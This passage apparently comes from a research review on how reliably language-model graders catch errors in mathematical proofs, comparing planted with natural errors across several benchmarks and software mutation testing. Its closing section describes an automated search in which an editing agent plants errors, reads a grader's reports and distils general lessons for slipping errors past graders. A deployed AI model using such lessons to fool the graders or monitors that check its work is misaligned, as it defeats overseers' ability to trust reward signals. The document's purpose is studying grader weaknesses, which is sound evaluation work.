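The researchers graded 48 machine-damaged solutions to the USAMO 2025 problems alongside the 48 hand-damaged ones to compare the two sets. The hand-made set was harder, with a QWK 0.07 lower on average. The models' results on the two sets correlated at 0.89, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed much less with the marks on the machine-made set than with those on the hand-made set.

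This is decent evidence that a machine can replace a human editor when the goal is to rank graders. It is not evidence about natural errors, because both sets contain only planted ones. The two sets also share reference solutions and marking schemes, and the machine had a human-made example to imitate.

The machine-made set also served as training data for graders. When Qwen3.5-9B had the reference solution and marking scheme, fine-tuning raised its agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), from 0.02 to 0.35 and cut its overmarking from 3.2 points to 0.3. With the same materials, Qwen3.5-27B improved from 0.36 to 0.47. Without them, both models stayed below 0.1. In that setting, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the 27B model's 3.4-point undermarking but left its QWK at 0.06. The model seems to have learned roughly what marks damaged solutions get, but not how to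 find the damage without the reference materials.

In a further check on natural errors, the fine-tuned models graded the model-written proofs that Ma and colleagues had collected and had experts mark. With materials, the smaller model improved from 0.70 to 0.79 and the larger one from 0.80 to 0.81. Without them, the smaller model improved from 0.47 to 0.53 and the larger one slipped from 0.49 to 0.48. So practice on planted errors carried over to natural ones for the smaller, weaker model. The experiment did not test whether a grader's score on planted errors predicts its score on natural ones.

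### Hidden premises and step-by-step grading

Each damaged proof in Saldivar and Slivinski has one planted error, so the detection rate can be measured for each type of error. The experiment compared two ways of using the same model. A holistic judge reads the whole proof once and gives an overall assessment. In structured grading, a model rewrites the proof as a series of steps and lists what has been established before and after each one. Each step has one justification, such as a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Specialised judges then check whether the justification accounts for every change between the two lists.

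Suppose a proof goes from $ax = bx$ to $a = b$. A reader of ordinary prose has to notice that $x$ might be zero, whereas the rewritten version presents the step as a computation that needs $x \neq 0$, and the judge can see that this is missing from the list of established facts. A citation of a nonexistent theorem should also be easier to catch, because a judge is assigned to check that citation. Saldivar and Slivinski therefore predicted that structured grading would do better on hidden premises and fabricated citations. They predicted little or no advantage on arithmetic errors, which are visible in either format, or on misapplied theorems, where the judge has to understand the theorem's conditions either way.

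The first test used the 24 hand-damaged proofs, with Claude Opus as the judge. Structured grading caught all 24. The holistic judge caught 22, and both errors it missed were hidden premises. The second test used 95 machine-damaged proofs and GPT-5.5.

| Type of error | Proofs | Caught by structured grading | Caught by the holistic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (91%) | 20 (63%) |
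| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90%) |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95%) | 19 (95%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (93%) | 13 (93%) |
| All | 95 | 90 (95%) | 79 (83%) |

The two methods disagreed on 13 proofs, and structured grading was right about 12 of them. If the methods were equally good, structured grading would be right about at least 12 of the 13 by chance less than once in 500 tries. The whole difference comes from hidden premises and fabricated citations, as predicted.

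The equal scores elsewhere are weaker evidence. With only 14 misapplied theorems, a score of 93% is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 99%, so one method could be much better than the other without this test showing it. The holistic judge's 63% on hidden premises is also uncertain, with a range of about 45% to 77%, but even at 77% the judge would miss nearly a quarter of these errors.

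The overall detection rates depend on the mix of errors the experimenters chose. Hidden premises make up a third of this set. If they made up 80% of the flaws in a policy's proofs and the detection rate for each type stayed the same, the holistic judge would catch about 69% of flaws instead of 83%. Structured grading would fall only from 95% to 92%.

The experiment's numbers are hard to apply to a grader used in training. The 95 arguments come from 15 subjects, including biology and economics, so only some are mathematics. The judges could also search the web, which probably made fabricated citations much easier to catch than they would be for a grader without search.

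Structured grading may also be stricter with all proofs, including sound ones. Neither method ended up rejecting any of the 6 sound proofs in the first test, but Saldivar and Slivinski give no false alarm count for the 15 in the second. In another of their experiments, a model answered 185 hard exam questions. The structured system certified 105 of the answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. A holistic judge that was allowed to abstain certified 148, of which 134 matched. The structured system let through fewer wrong answers (9 against 14) but also far fewer right ones. It declined to certify 43% of the answers, which would matter in training, where leaving a correct proof unrewarded also pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

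### Choosing between two Lean proofs

The benchmark by Ulusan and colleagues contains 250 pairs of Lean proofs of olympiad-level theorems, with one correct and one incorrect proof in each pair. The grader has to tell which is which without running Lean. Lean would reject every incorrect proof, but its yes-or-no answer doesn't measure partial progress. The benchmark is meant to help choose models that could reward that progress.

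There are 50 pairs for each of five strategies, and only the first of these damages a correct proof:

- **Minimal change.** Claude Opus 4.5 alters one detail of a correct proof. For example, a proof of $a < c$ from $a < b$ and $b < c$ might supply the two inequalities in the wrong order.
- **Natural-language justification.** Claude takes a failed attempt by a theorem-proving model and adds comments that defend its reasoning.
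- **Python code.** Claude writes a program that tries to solve the problem, and this stands in for the proof.
- **Forced mistakes.** Claude writes a wrong proof from scratch, with errors that are common in machine-written Lean, such as using the wrong lemma.
- **Verbose proof.** Claude writes a long and elaborate proof that does not work.

In the main test, a model saw both proofs and had to pick the correct one twice, with the order reversed the second time. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Testing both orders was necessary because DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B mostly chose whichever proof came first. It picked the correct proof 95% of the time when that proof came first and 10% of the time when it came second.

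| Strategy | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | RISE-Judge-7B | Gödel-Prover-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | 46% | 26% | 44% | 16% | 8% |
| Natural-language justification | 52% | 40% | 44% | 40% | 28% |
| Python code | 72% | 38% | 96% | 96% | 46% |
| Forced mistakes | 50% | 46% | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| Verbose proof | 60% | 36% | 20% | 0% | 22% |

Minimal changes were the hardest category for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 did no better than chance on them. These pairs most resemble the planted errors described so far, because only one detail of the proof is wrong.

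Selene and RISE-Judge, two models trained to compare answers, almost always distinguished a Lean proof from a Python program, but they did badly when the wrong proof was long or contained typical Lean mistakes. RISE-Judge never passed the test on verbose proofs. The order of the proofs cannot be the only reason, because when RISE-Judge scored proofs one at a time, it gave the correct proof the higher score in only 2% of these pairs (ties counted as failures). It may have treated length as a sign of quality, or it may have been unable to distinguish the proofs.

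The Python results for the general models are inconsistent. The paper's text gives 94–100% for most frontier models, but its table gives 72% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38% for GPT-5.2. If the table is right, these models sometimes preferred a program to a proof, perhaps because the program reached the right answer.

Gödel-Prover is trained to write Lean proofs, but it was among the worst at judging them. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that such models learn from correct proofs and get little training in finding mistakes. Being good at writing proofs is therefore a poor reason to choose a model as a grader. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher.

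### Errors in whole research papers

A grader for research-level proofs has to find a flaw among many pages of sound material. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 713 damaged versions of papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a paper's main claims, then edited the text to undermine one of them, changing several passages when needed to keep the paper consistent. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from each model. Five models read the damaged versions, and each returned up to ten excerpts per paper, ranked by how serious the error seemed.

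GPT-5 did best, but it returned an excerpt that matched the planted error in only 39% of cases. DeepSeek Reasoner did so in 35% of cases, and Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in between 20% and 23%. When only the top-ranked excerpt counted, no model found the error in more than 9% of cases.

These figures are low partly because the errors were filtered for difficulty. After a model planted an error, the same model tried to find it, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error that it found. They also discarded errors that the model predicted would be too easy. Only 5% of the errors planted by GPT-5 and 32% of those planted by Gemini survived all the filters. The surviving errors are difficult for other models but adversarial for the model that planted them, so 39% does not estimate how often GPT-5 would catch an ordinary mistake in a paper.

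GPT-5 missed all of its own surviving errors during filtering, yet found 31% of them in the main test. The main test used a more lenient rule for matching excerpts, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest suggests that many misses are partly luck, so a grader that misses an error once may find it on another attempt.

Doubtful labels can explain only a little of the poor performance. In a sample of 59 errors from each model, human reviewers accepted 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's as real. The lack of evidence on false alarms is a bigger gap, because every version contained a planted error and GPT-5 returned between eight and nine excerpts per version with no penalty to its score.

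### Which errors graders catch

The headline numbers from these tests do not belong on one scale.

| Test | Material | What counts as success | Result of guessing | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ospanov and colleagues | 48 olympiad solutions | mark close to the expert's | QWK of about 0 | QWK below 0.70 |
| Saldivar and Slivinski | 95 short arguments | planted error caught | equal to the false alarm rate | 95% |
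| Ulusan and colleagues, minimal changes | 50 pairs of Lean proofs | correct proof chosen in both orders | 25% | 46% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 damaged versions of research papers | one of ten excerpts matches the error | close to 0% | 39% |

The 95% figure for prose and the 46% figure for Lean are not directly comparable, because the Lean figure counts only cases where the model picks the right proof in both orders. A model that picks the right proof 68% of the time in each order would score about 46% if its two choices were independent. The two tests also used different models, and only one allowed web search. A QWK cannot be converted into a detection rate, because it also depends on how many points the grader deducts.

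Comparisons within one test are safer because the scoring rule is the same. The clearest difference is between false statements and missing ones. The holistic judge caught 95% of arithmetic errors and 63% of hidden premises. A grader can find an arithmetic error by redoing the calculation, but a missing condition leaves every visible line looking reasonable, so the grader has to work out what should be there.

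The olympiad results fit this pattern but do not confirm it, because Ospanov and colleagues do not break down the grading results by type of error. Only 8 of the 71 planted errors were computational slips, while 33 were logical gaps or incomplete justifications, so a tendency to miss omissions would help explain why the graders were so generous. The graders may also have misjudged how serious the errors were. When Ma and colleagues examined their own grader's mistakes on natural errors, they found that it often treated a false general claim as a "missing justification" and gave partial credit, even though the whole argument depended on the claim.

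There is little evidence that the same types of error are hardest for every grader. The filtering stage in the research-paper test allows a rough comparison, because it records how many of its own planted errors each model found again. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61% of its errors in proofs and algorithms and 44% of those in assumptions, while GPT-5 found 53% of its errors in proofs and algorithms and 63% of those in assumptions. These figures depend on the planting as well as the detection, since each model was searching for its own errors and had already removed the ones it considered easy. Still, they are a good reason to measure each grader separately instead of assuming that a type of error is easy because another model caught it.

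The direction of graders' errors is more consistent. Most of the olympiad graders overmarked, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* likewise found that the top models accepted wrong formal proofs more often than they rejected sound ones. Being too lenient is the more dangerous error for a grader used as a reward.

Comparisons between error types would be more convincing if each type appeared in the same set of proofs. If hidden premises are in harder proofs than arithmetic errors are, some of the difference in detection comes from the proofs. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) avoids this problem in its test of a judge that checks worked solutions. It makes five versions of each of 720 solutions, one unedited and four that each contain a different planted error. In one version, a single number in the middle of the reasoning is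 wrong but the final answer is still correct. In another, the same wrong number replaces the final answer wherever it appears, so the reasoning consistently supports the wrong answer.

Fixed rules make these edits, and they can change numbers but can't introduce most of the errors that graders find hard to detect. Comparing detection rates for hidden premises, misapplied theorems and arithmetic errors on the same proofs would require a person or a language model to insert each type of error into every proof.

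## Planted errors compared with natural errors

The proofs a grader reads during training contain natural errors, so a planted-error test is useful only if graders that catch planted errors also tend to catch natural ones. The correlation of 0.89 between the hand-damaged and machine-damaged solutions of Ospanov and colleagues does not show whether they do, because the errors in both sets were planted.

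The proof-checking part of ProofGrid has both kinds of error, but at most 38 of its 300 proofs contain injected errors, so a grader's overall score mostly reflects its performance on natural errors. Scoring the injected errors separately would not help much because the sample is so small. Even if all 38 proofs contained injected errors and a grader caught 30 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 89%.

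*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* also found with ProofGrid that models often write invalid steps in their own proofs but reject the same inferences when shown them in isolation. So whether a model notices an error depends on the surrounding context as well as the type of error.

### The same mistakes in different places

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether training on planted errors teaches a model to notice its own. They used three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and two tasks, step-by-step multiplication of four-digit numbers and 4 × 4 Sudoku.

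The researchers first trained models on correct worked solutions and studied the mistakes these models still made. Then they wrote a program to imitate those mistakes. In multiplication problems, half of the errors planted in addition steps were carrying errors, such as adding 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252 instead of 96,252. The others changed a digit or two, or added a small random number.

The program planted between one and four errors at random positions in 20% of the training solutions. It followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. Training taught the model to produce those words and the correct step, but not the wrong step.

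The planted errors closely matched the natural ones. For each model, the researchers took 100 of its incorrect multiplication solutions and generated 10,000 planted errors at the point of the first mistake. The model's exact wrong step appeared among them in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama 3.2 and 99.0% for Gemma 3.

The researchers tested the trained models by having them continue solutions that stopped just after the first wrong step. The natural errors came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

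| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Gemma's result is the most informative, because it missed four-fifths of its natural errors even though the planted errors included almost all of them. The Sudoku result is more dramatic, but the researchers measured the match between planted and natural errors only for multiplication. Recognising an error was also easier than fixing it. Qwen corrected 99% of planted errors in multiplication but only 40% of natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the same wrong step.

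Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's own errors depend on context, unlike the planted ones. The program placed errors at random, whereas a model makes mistakes where it assigns the wrong step a high probability. Those are also the places where it is least likely to detect the error.

This matters for any test that matches only the types of error. Let $w(t,c)$ be the share of errors that have type $t$ and occur in context $c$, and let $\mu(t,c)$ be the grader's miss rate for them. The overall miss rate is

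$$\sum_{t,c} w(t,c)\,\mu(t,c).$$

Matching the types makes the total for each type $t$ correct, but the contexts can still differ. Suppose a grader misses 10% of carrying errors in easy places and 60% in hard places. If 10% of places are hard and the experimenter plants carrying errors at random, the grader misses 15% of them. If the policy makes 80% of its carrying errors in hard places, the grader misses 50% of the policy's errors, even though both sets contain only carrying errors.

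The experiment is only indirect evidence about proof graders. The models were tiny, and they were continuing a solution, not judging someone else's. A grader that differs from the policy may also have difficulty in different places. The problem should be worst when the grader and the policy tend to make the same mistakes.

The text around an error can also reveal it. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed a number in correct solutions to arithmetic word problems and let three models continue from there. All three recovered more often when the number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. GPT-4 recovered most often when the wrong number contradicted something earlier in the text, and least often when the same wrong number had already appeared twice. Natural errors often resemble this last case.

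When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random non-numerical characters earlier in the solution, all three models recovered from the numerical error more often, even though this damage was irrelevant to the error. A clumsy edit to a proof might alert a grader in the same way, raising its detection rate on planted errors without helping it catch errors from a policy that writes clean prose. Wu and colleagues had a related problem when they used language models to plant errors, because the models often announced the mistake or made an implausible one.

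### Critics trained on inserted bugs

An older experiment with computer code found better transfer from planted to natural errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Many of the bugs were therefore adversarial errors. The contractors then ranked critiques of the damaged code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rank highly.

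The researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of this code to human ones 63% of the time. On code with inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time.

The inserted bugs seem to have been essential to the training, since critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. If so, planted errors can be good training material even when they don't resemble natural ones, because everyone knows the right answer.

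Without an added search procedure, however, the critic did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It also learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A proof grader trained on a fixed list of planted errors could develop the same blind spots, and a test drawn from that list would not reveal them.

The natural bugs in this study were also unusually easy to find, since a person had already caught every one. McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot. To look for natural errors that people had missed, they ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, only 6% received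 similarly poor ratings.

CriticGPT's successes did not extend to very hard problems. In a separate experiment with competition programming, contractors had to choose between a working program and a failing one, and critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help them. Finding a working program for these problems had taken many attempts, and the critics could not spot the bugs in the failed attempts.

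CriticGPT and the arithmetic models differ in too many ways for us to tell why transfer was better in one experiment than in the other. CriticGPT was much larger, it reviewed finished work, and people chose where to put each bug. The measures also differed, because a preference for critiques is not a detection rate. Still, both experiments show that a good score on planted errors can overstate performance on natural ones, even after training that helps with both. The same caution applies to the fine-tuned graders of Ospanov and colleagues, where training on damaged solutions improved the smaller model's performance on natural errors but hardly changed the larger model's.

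### Miss rates on model-written proofs

Measuring a grader on natural errors takes a lot of expert time. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 proofs. Five models had written the proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate or early graduate level. Seven models, some of which had also written proofs, then graded the proofs with a marking scheme.

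Marks ran from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best grader, passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 passed 40% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. False alarms were much rarer. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, failing 12% of the proofs that experts had passed.

Overall pass rates are a poor check on a grader because wrong passes and wrong fails can nearly cancel out. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72% of all proofs, close to the experts' 68%, but out of every 100 proofs, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8.

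Grading errors also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick gave marks 0.36 too high on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max gave marks 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave marks about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues think these models were too harsh because experts in complex analysis accept standard steps without a full derivation. A planted-error test built mainly from one subject could therefore misrepresent how well a model grades proofs in other subjects.

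Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. The correlations were weak, at about 0.16 and 0.17, but a planted-error test would probably miss this bias because a damaged proof usually has the same formatting as the original. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no sign that graders favoured proofs by models from their own family. This is some evidence against shared blind spots, although average marks could hide a few errors that related models both overlook.

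*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders on 888 model-written proofs for problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts had judged each proof and identified the errors. The table shows how often graders accepted flawed proofs, how often they failed to reject them for the right reason, and how often they rejected sound ones.

| Grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs not rejected for the right reason | Sound proofs rejected |
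|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 27% | 45% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 44% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 49% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37% | 50% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 68% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 65% | 4% |

These graders differ mostly in strictness. Those that caught more flawed proofs generally rejected more sound ones too, although GPT-5.2 rejected the most sound proofs without catching the most flawed ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

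GPT-OSS-120B accepted 61% of the flawed proofs, although Grayzel found that it did no worse than expensive graders on pass/fail decisions about olympiad proofs. The mathematics here is more advanced, and Kong and colleagues also made the test harder by selecting plausible proofs that another model judged inconsistently across several attempts. These miss rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on a random sample of natural errors.

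Natural errors also rarely occur alone. Kong and colleagues had experts read each proof to the end because model-written proofs often contain minor slips before the error that makes them invalid. Most planted-error tests have one intended flaw per proof. A grader can reject a proof with natural errors because of a harmless slip and get credit for the right verdict without noticing the fatal error. That may explain part of the gap between the first two columns of the table.

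### Errors in research mathematics

Mathematicians' mistakes are another source of natural errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced a correction. The papers contained 109 known errors. GPT-5.4 mini read each paper eight times, but its combined reports still missed roughly 40% of the errors. On competition proofs written by models, eight readings found about 90% of the wrong steps.

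The researchers also tried a method that rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks them separately. This method found more errors in the research papers and raised fewer false alarms, but it still missed about 40% of the errors. The true miss rate may be higher, because a report counted as correct if it named the right lemma or theorem, even if it gave the wrong reason.

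These natural errors look easier to find than the planted errors Xi and colleagues used in research papers, where GPT-5 found only 39%. The two tests used different fields, models and scoring rules, and Xi and colleagues had discarded the errors that were easy to find. Planted errors can therefore be easier or harder to find than a policy's real mistakes, depending on how the experimenter chose them.

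Barkallah and colleagues also used 16 model-written attempts at research problems that mathematicians had refereed in a project called First Proof. Thirteen of the attempts contained a total of 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof directly, and reading the proofs again barely helped. With the modular method, it found 66% in one run and 71% after several.

These percentages are rough because they are based on only 24 errors. But repeated direct readings did not improve the results, which is a bad sign for training because a grader that misses the same errors every time will reward them whenever they appear.

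### Which natural errors graders miss

Kong and colleagues classified the errors in the flawed proofs that two graders had accepted. They did the same for the failed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh had written for a related set of problems.

| Type of error | Missed by GPT-5.5-xhigh | Missed by Intern-S2-Preview-35B | In GPT-5.5-xhigh's own failed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy (wrong goal or misread problem) | 11 (10%) | 34 (14%) | 41 (44%) |
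| Assumption (unsupported premise or misapplied theorem) | 1 (1%) | 5 (2%) | 12 (13%) |
| Reasoning (logical leap, circularity, false claim or miscalculation) | 74 (66%) | 152 (61%) | 26 (28%) |
| Structure (incomplete argument or wrong reference to an earlier step) | 25 (22%) | 59 (24%) | 2 (2%) |
| Other | 1 (1%) | 1 (0%) | 13 (14%) |
| All | 112 | 251 | 94 |

The first two columns are shares of the missed errors, not miss rates. An error type might make up a large share because graders find it difficult or because it is common in the test. Even so, the misses differ greatly from those on planted errors. When GPT-5.5 judged Saldivar and Slivinski's damaged proofs in a single reading, 12 of its 16 misses were hidden premises. On the natural errors here, unsupported premises and misapplied theorems together made up only one of its 112 misses.

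Some of that contrast comes from the labels, because a hidden premise in one scheme could be a logical leap in the other. Saldivar and Slivinski also chose to make a third of their errors hidden premises. But the comparison shows that the most common miss in a planted-error test need not be the most common miss in practice.

GPT-5.5-xhigh rarely left its own arguments incomplete, yet it accepted 25 proofs with structural errors. ProofGrid found the opposite pattern, with models making errors that they could recognise elsewhere. The errors a model makes in its own proofs are therefore an unreliable guide to which errors it will catch as a grader.

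Graders can also accept a false statement when a proof appears to derive it. In one olympiad solution that Barkallah and colleagues discuss, the model showed that a set $S$ could not contain both $d$ and $-d$, but later used this as if all nonzero members of $S$ had the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ meets the first condition but not the second. The two statements sound alike and appear far apart in the proof, so a reader who only roughly remembers the earlier result could easily accept the later one. The modular method caught this error by putting the two statements side by side.

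*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* describes two ways graders missed errors in model-written olympiad proofs. Sometimes the grader repeated the flawed reasoning and marked it valid. At other times it identified a missing justification, supplied one itself and accepted the proof. Both can happen with planted errors too, but a grader seems more likely to repeat a flawed argument that a language model would naturally produce.

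Some of these misses were due to the prompt rather than a lack of ability. The researchers searched for prompts to help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model caught nearly all of the flawed proofs when the results from twelve prompts were combined, and 108 with the strictest prompt alone. One of the twelve included an instruction to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial, so the model's habit of filling gaps helped it find them. A planted-error result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

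### Artificial faults in software testing

Software engineers have studied a similar question for much longer. To judge a set of tests, they make many copies of a working program, each with a small change, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than". The mutation score is the share of these altered programs, called mutants, that fail at least one test. Researchers have long disagreed about how well this score predicts how well the tests detect real bugs.

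Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) also concludes from earlier research that hand-planted faults can make a set of tests look worse than it is. Similarly, the bugs inserted for CriticGPT were harder than the natural ones that people had caught.

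Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they took a set of tests that missed it and added or changed one test so that the set detected it. They counted the fault as coupled to the mutants if the improved set also detected more mutants, which was true of 73% of the faults.

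Part of this result comes from tests that run more of the program. The mutation score rose in 94% of comparisons when the new test ran code that the old tests had not reached, and in 59% when it did not.

The other 95 faults were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues thought that stronger versions of existing edits, such as swapping two arguments of the same type, would cover 25 of them, and that new kinds of edit would cover 7. For the remaining 63, or 18% of all the faults, they saw no obvious edit that would produce a suitable mutant.

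Papadakis and colleagues (2018), however, found only weak correlations between mutation scores and real fault detection after controlling for the number of tests, as *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports. Larger sets of tests catch more mutants and more real faults, so the two rates can rise together even if mutation scores are a poor measure of the quality of individual tests. Just and colleagues had controlled for how much of the program the tests ran, which is different from controlling for the number of tests.

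Later studies suggest that only some mutants are informative. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used them wrote more and better tests, and that mutants were coupled to real high-priority bugs. Mutants can therefore be useful for revealing gaps in a set of tests even if the mutation score is a poor estimate of how many real bugs the tests will catch.

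For proof graders, strictness could mislead in the same way as the number of tests. Three graders that reject 20%, 50% and 80% of proofs at random would detect 20%, 50% and 80% of planted errors, and the same percentages of natural ones. Their detection rates on the two kinds of error would correlate perfectly, although none of the graders has any skill. McAleese and colleagues saw a milder version of this with real critics, as those that reported more imaginary bugs also caught more of both the inserted and the natural bugs.

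A convincing study would therefore compare graders at the same false alarm rate, then check whether those that catch more planted errors also catch more natural ones. None of the experiments described here does this for written proofs.

### Natural errors that a local edit cannot represent

Just as 63 real faults had no matching mutant, some natural errors in proofs have no matching planted error. A local edit starts from a correct proof, so the theorem is true, the overall plan works and most lines are right. A policy's failed proof may have none of these properties.

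Wrong strategies are the clearest example. Take the theorem that if 3 divides $n^2$, then 3 divides $n$. A model might try to prove it by induction, assuming the result for $n$ and deriving it for $n+1$. The result for one number implies nothing useful about the next, so a proof that relies on this assumption will have a hidden gap somewhere. No small change to the proof by cases produces such an argument, because the original contains no induction. The reversed implication described earlier is also a strategy error, and it required replacing the whole argument, which is easy for a three-line proof but not for a three-page one.

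A proof of a false claim also has no correct original to damage. An experimenter can sometimes get around this by editing the theorem as well. If 4 replaces 3 throughout the example, the theorem becomes "if 4 divides $n^2$, then 4 divides $n$", which fails for $n = 2$. The edited proof considers $n = 4k+1$ and $n = 4k-1$ and finds

$$(4k \pm 1)^2 = 4(4k^2 \pm 2k) + 1.$$

Both equations are correct. The proof leaves out numbers of the form $4k+2$, which are exactly the numbers for which the claim fails. But this trick only produces false claims that closely resemble known theorems. In one of the corrected papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected, an author notes that a lemma's proof is wrong and that nobody knows whether the main result is true. An experimenter who starts from correct proofs cannot create a case like that.

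The same limit applies to unsolved problems and to problems so hard that the experimenter has no correct proof to edit. In training, accepting a flawed proof does the most damage when the problem is hard.

An alternative to planting errors is to start with a naturally flawed proof and repair it. Kong and colleagues did this to train a grader. They had models fix flawed proofs by following the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs to about 2,000 expert annotations. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the detection rate rose from 52% to 77%, and to 85% when a proof had to pass eight separate readings to be accepted. False alarms fell from 24% to 21%. Each repaired proof and its original make a pair much like those in a planted-error test, except that the flaw is natural. But a proof with a hopeless strategy has to be rewritten from scratch, and a proof of a false claim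 cannot be repaired at all.

A test that leaves out strategy errors can give a very uncertain result. Suppose that 44% of a policy's flawed proofs have strategy errors, as for GPT-5.5-xhigh, and that a grader catches 90% of other errors. Its overall detection rate could then be anywhere from 50%, if it catches no strategy errors, to 94%, if it catches them all. Having experts grade a small sample of the policy's own proofs would narrow this range considerably. At the pace of the experts in QEDBench, grading 50 proofs would take about 40 hours.

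## Errors searched for against a particular grader

A planted-error test becomes a search when the editor sees the grader's verdicts. The editor can then drop or revise the errors that the grader catches and keep the ones it misses. The errors that survive are adversarial errors, chosen because the grader missed them, so a miss rate measured on them doesn't mean the same thing as one measured on a list fixed in advance.

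Two earlier projects did part of this. Xi and colleagues discarded every error that the model could find again after planting it, but did not revise the rest. McAleese and colleagues let contractors test their bugs on a critic and updated the critic twice during the project. They report that this made the bugs noticeably subtler for both people and critics. Shabadi and colleagues automated the whole loop for mathematical proofs.

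### From search to written lessons

The search starts with a proof that the researchers believe is sound. An editing agent, a language model that can read and change files, adds one error and writes an explanation of it. After a checker confirms the error, a blind grader, which never sees the explanation, receives the problem and the altered proof. The grader lists every error it can find, under instructions not to assume that there is one.

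The editor then reads the grader's full report and tries again, starting from the original proof but with access to its earlier attempts. Once one trick works, the editor could keep submitting it, so the researchers award points for variety. The editor earns one point the first time the grader misses a new kind of error, a quarter of a point for a new kind that the grader catches, and nothing for repeats. These points appear only in the editor's instructions and feedback and do not change its weights, as training a generator by reward would. Unlike gradient-based attacks, the search needs no access to the grader's internals.

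Another agent then reads the record of attempts and writes general lessons. It may treat a lesson as successful only if the error was confirmed and the grader missed it. The lessons may not include names or numbers from particular proofs.

The last stage tests the lessons on proofs that were not used in the search. One editor receives the lessons, and a control editor receives the same instructions without them. Each editor produces each damaged proof in a fresh session with a single attempt, so neither can adapt to the grader's report on that proof. Three separate blind graders then review each confirmed error, and a review that does not identify the error counts as a miss.

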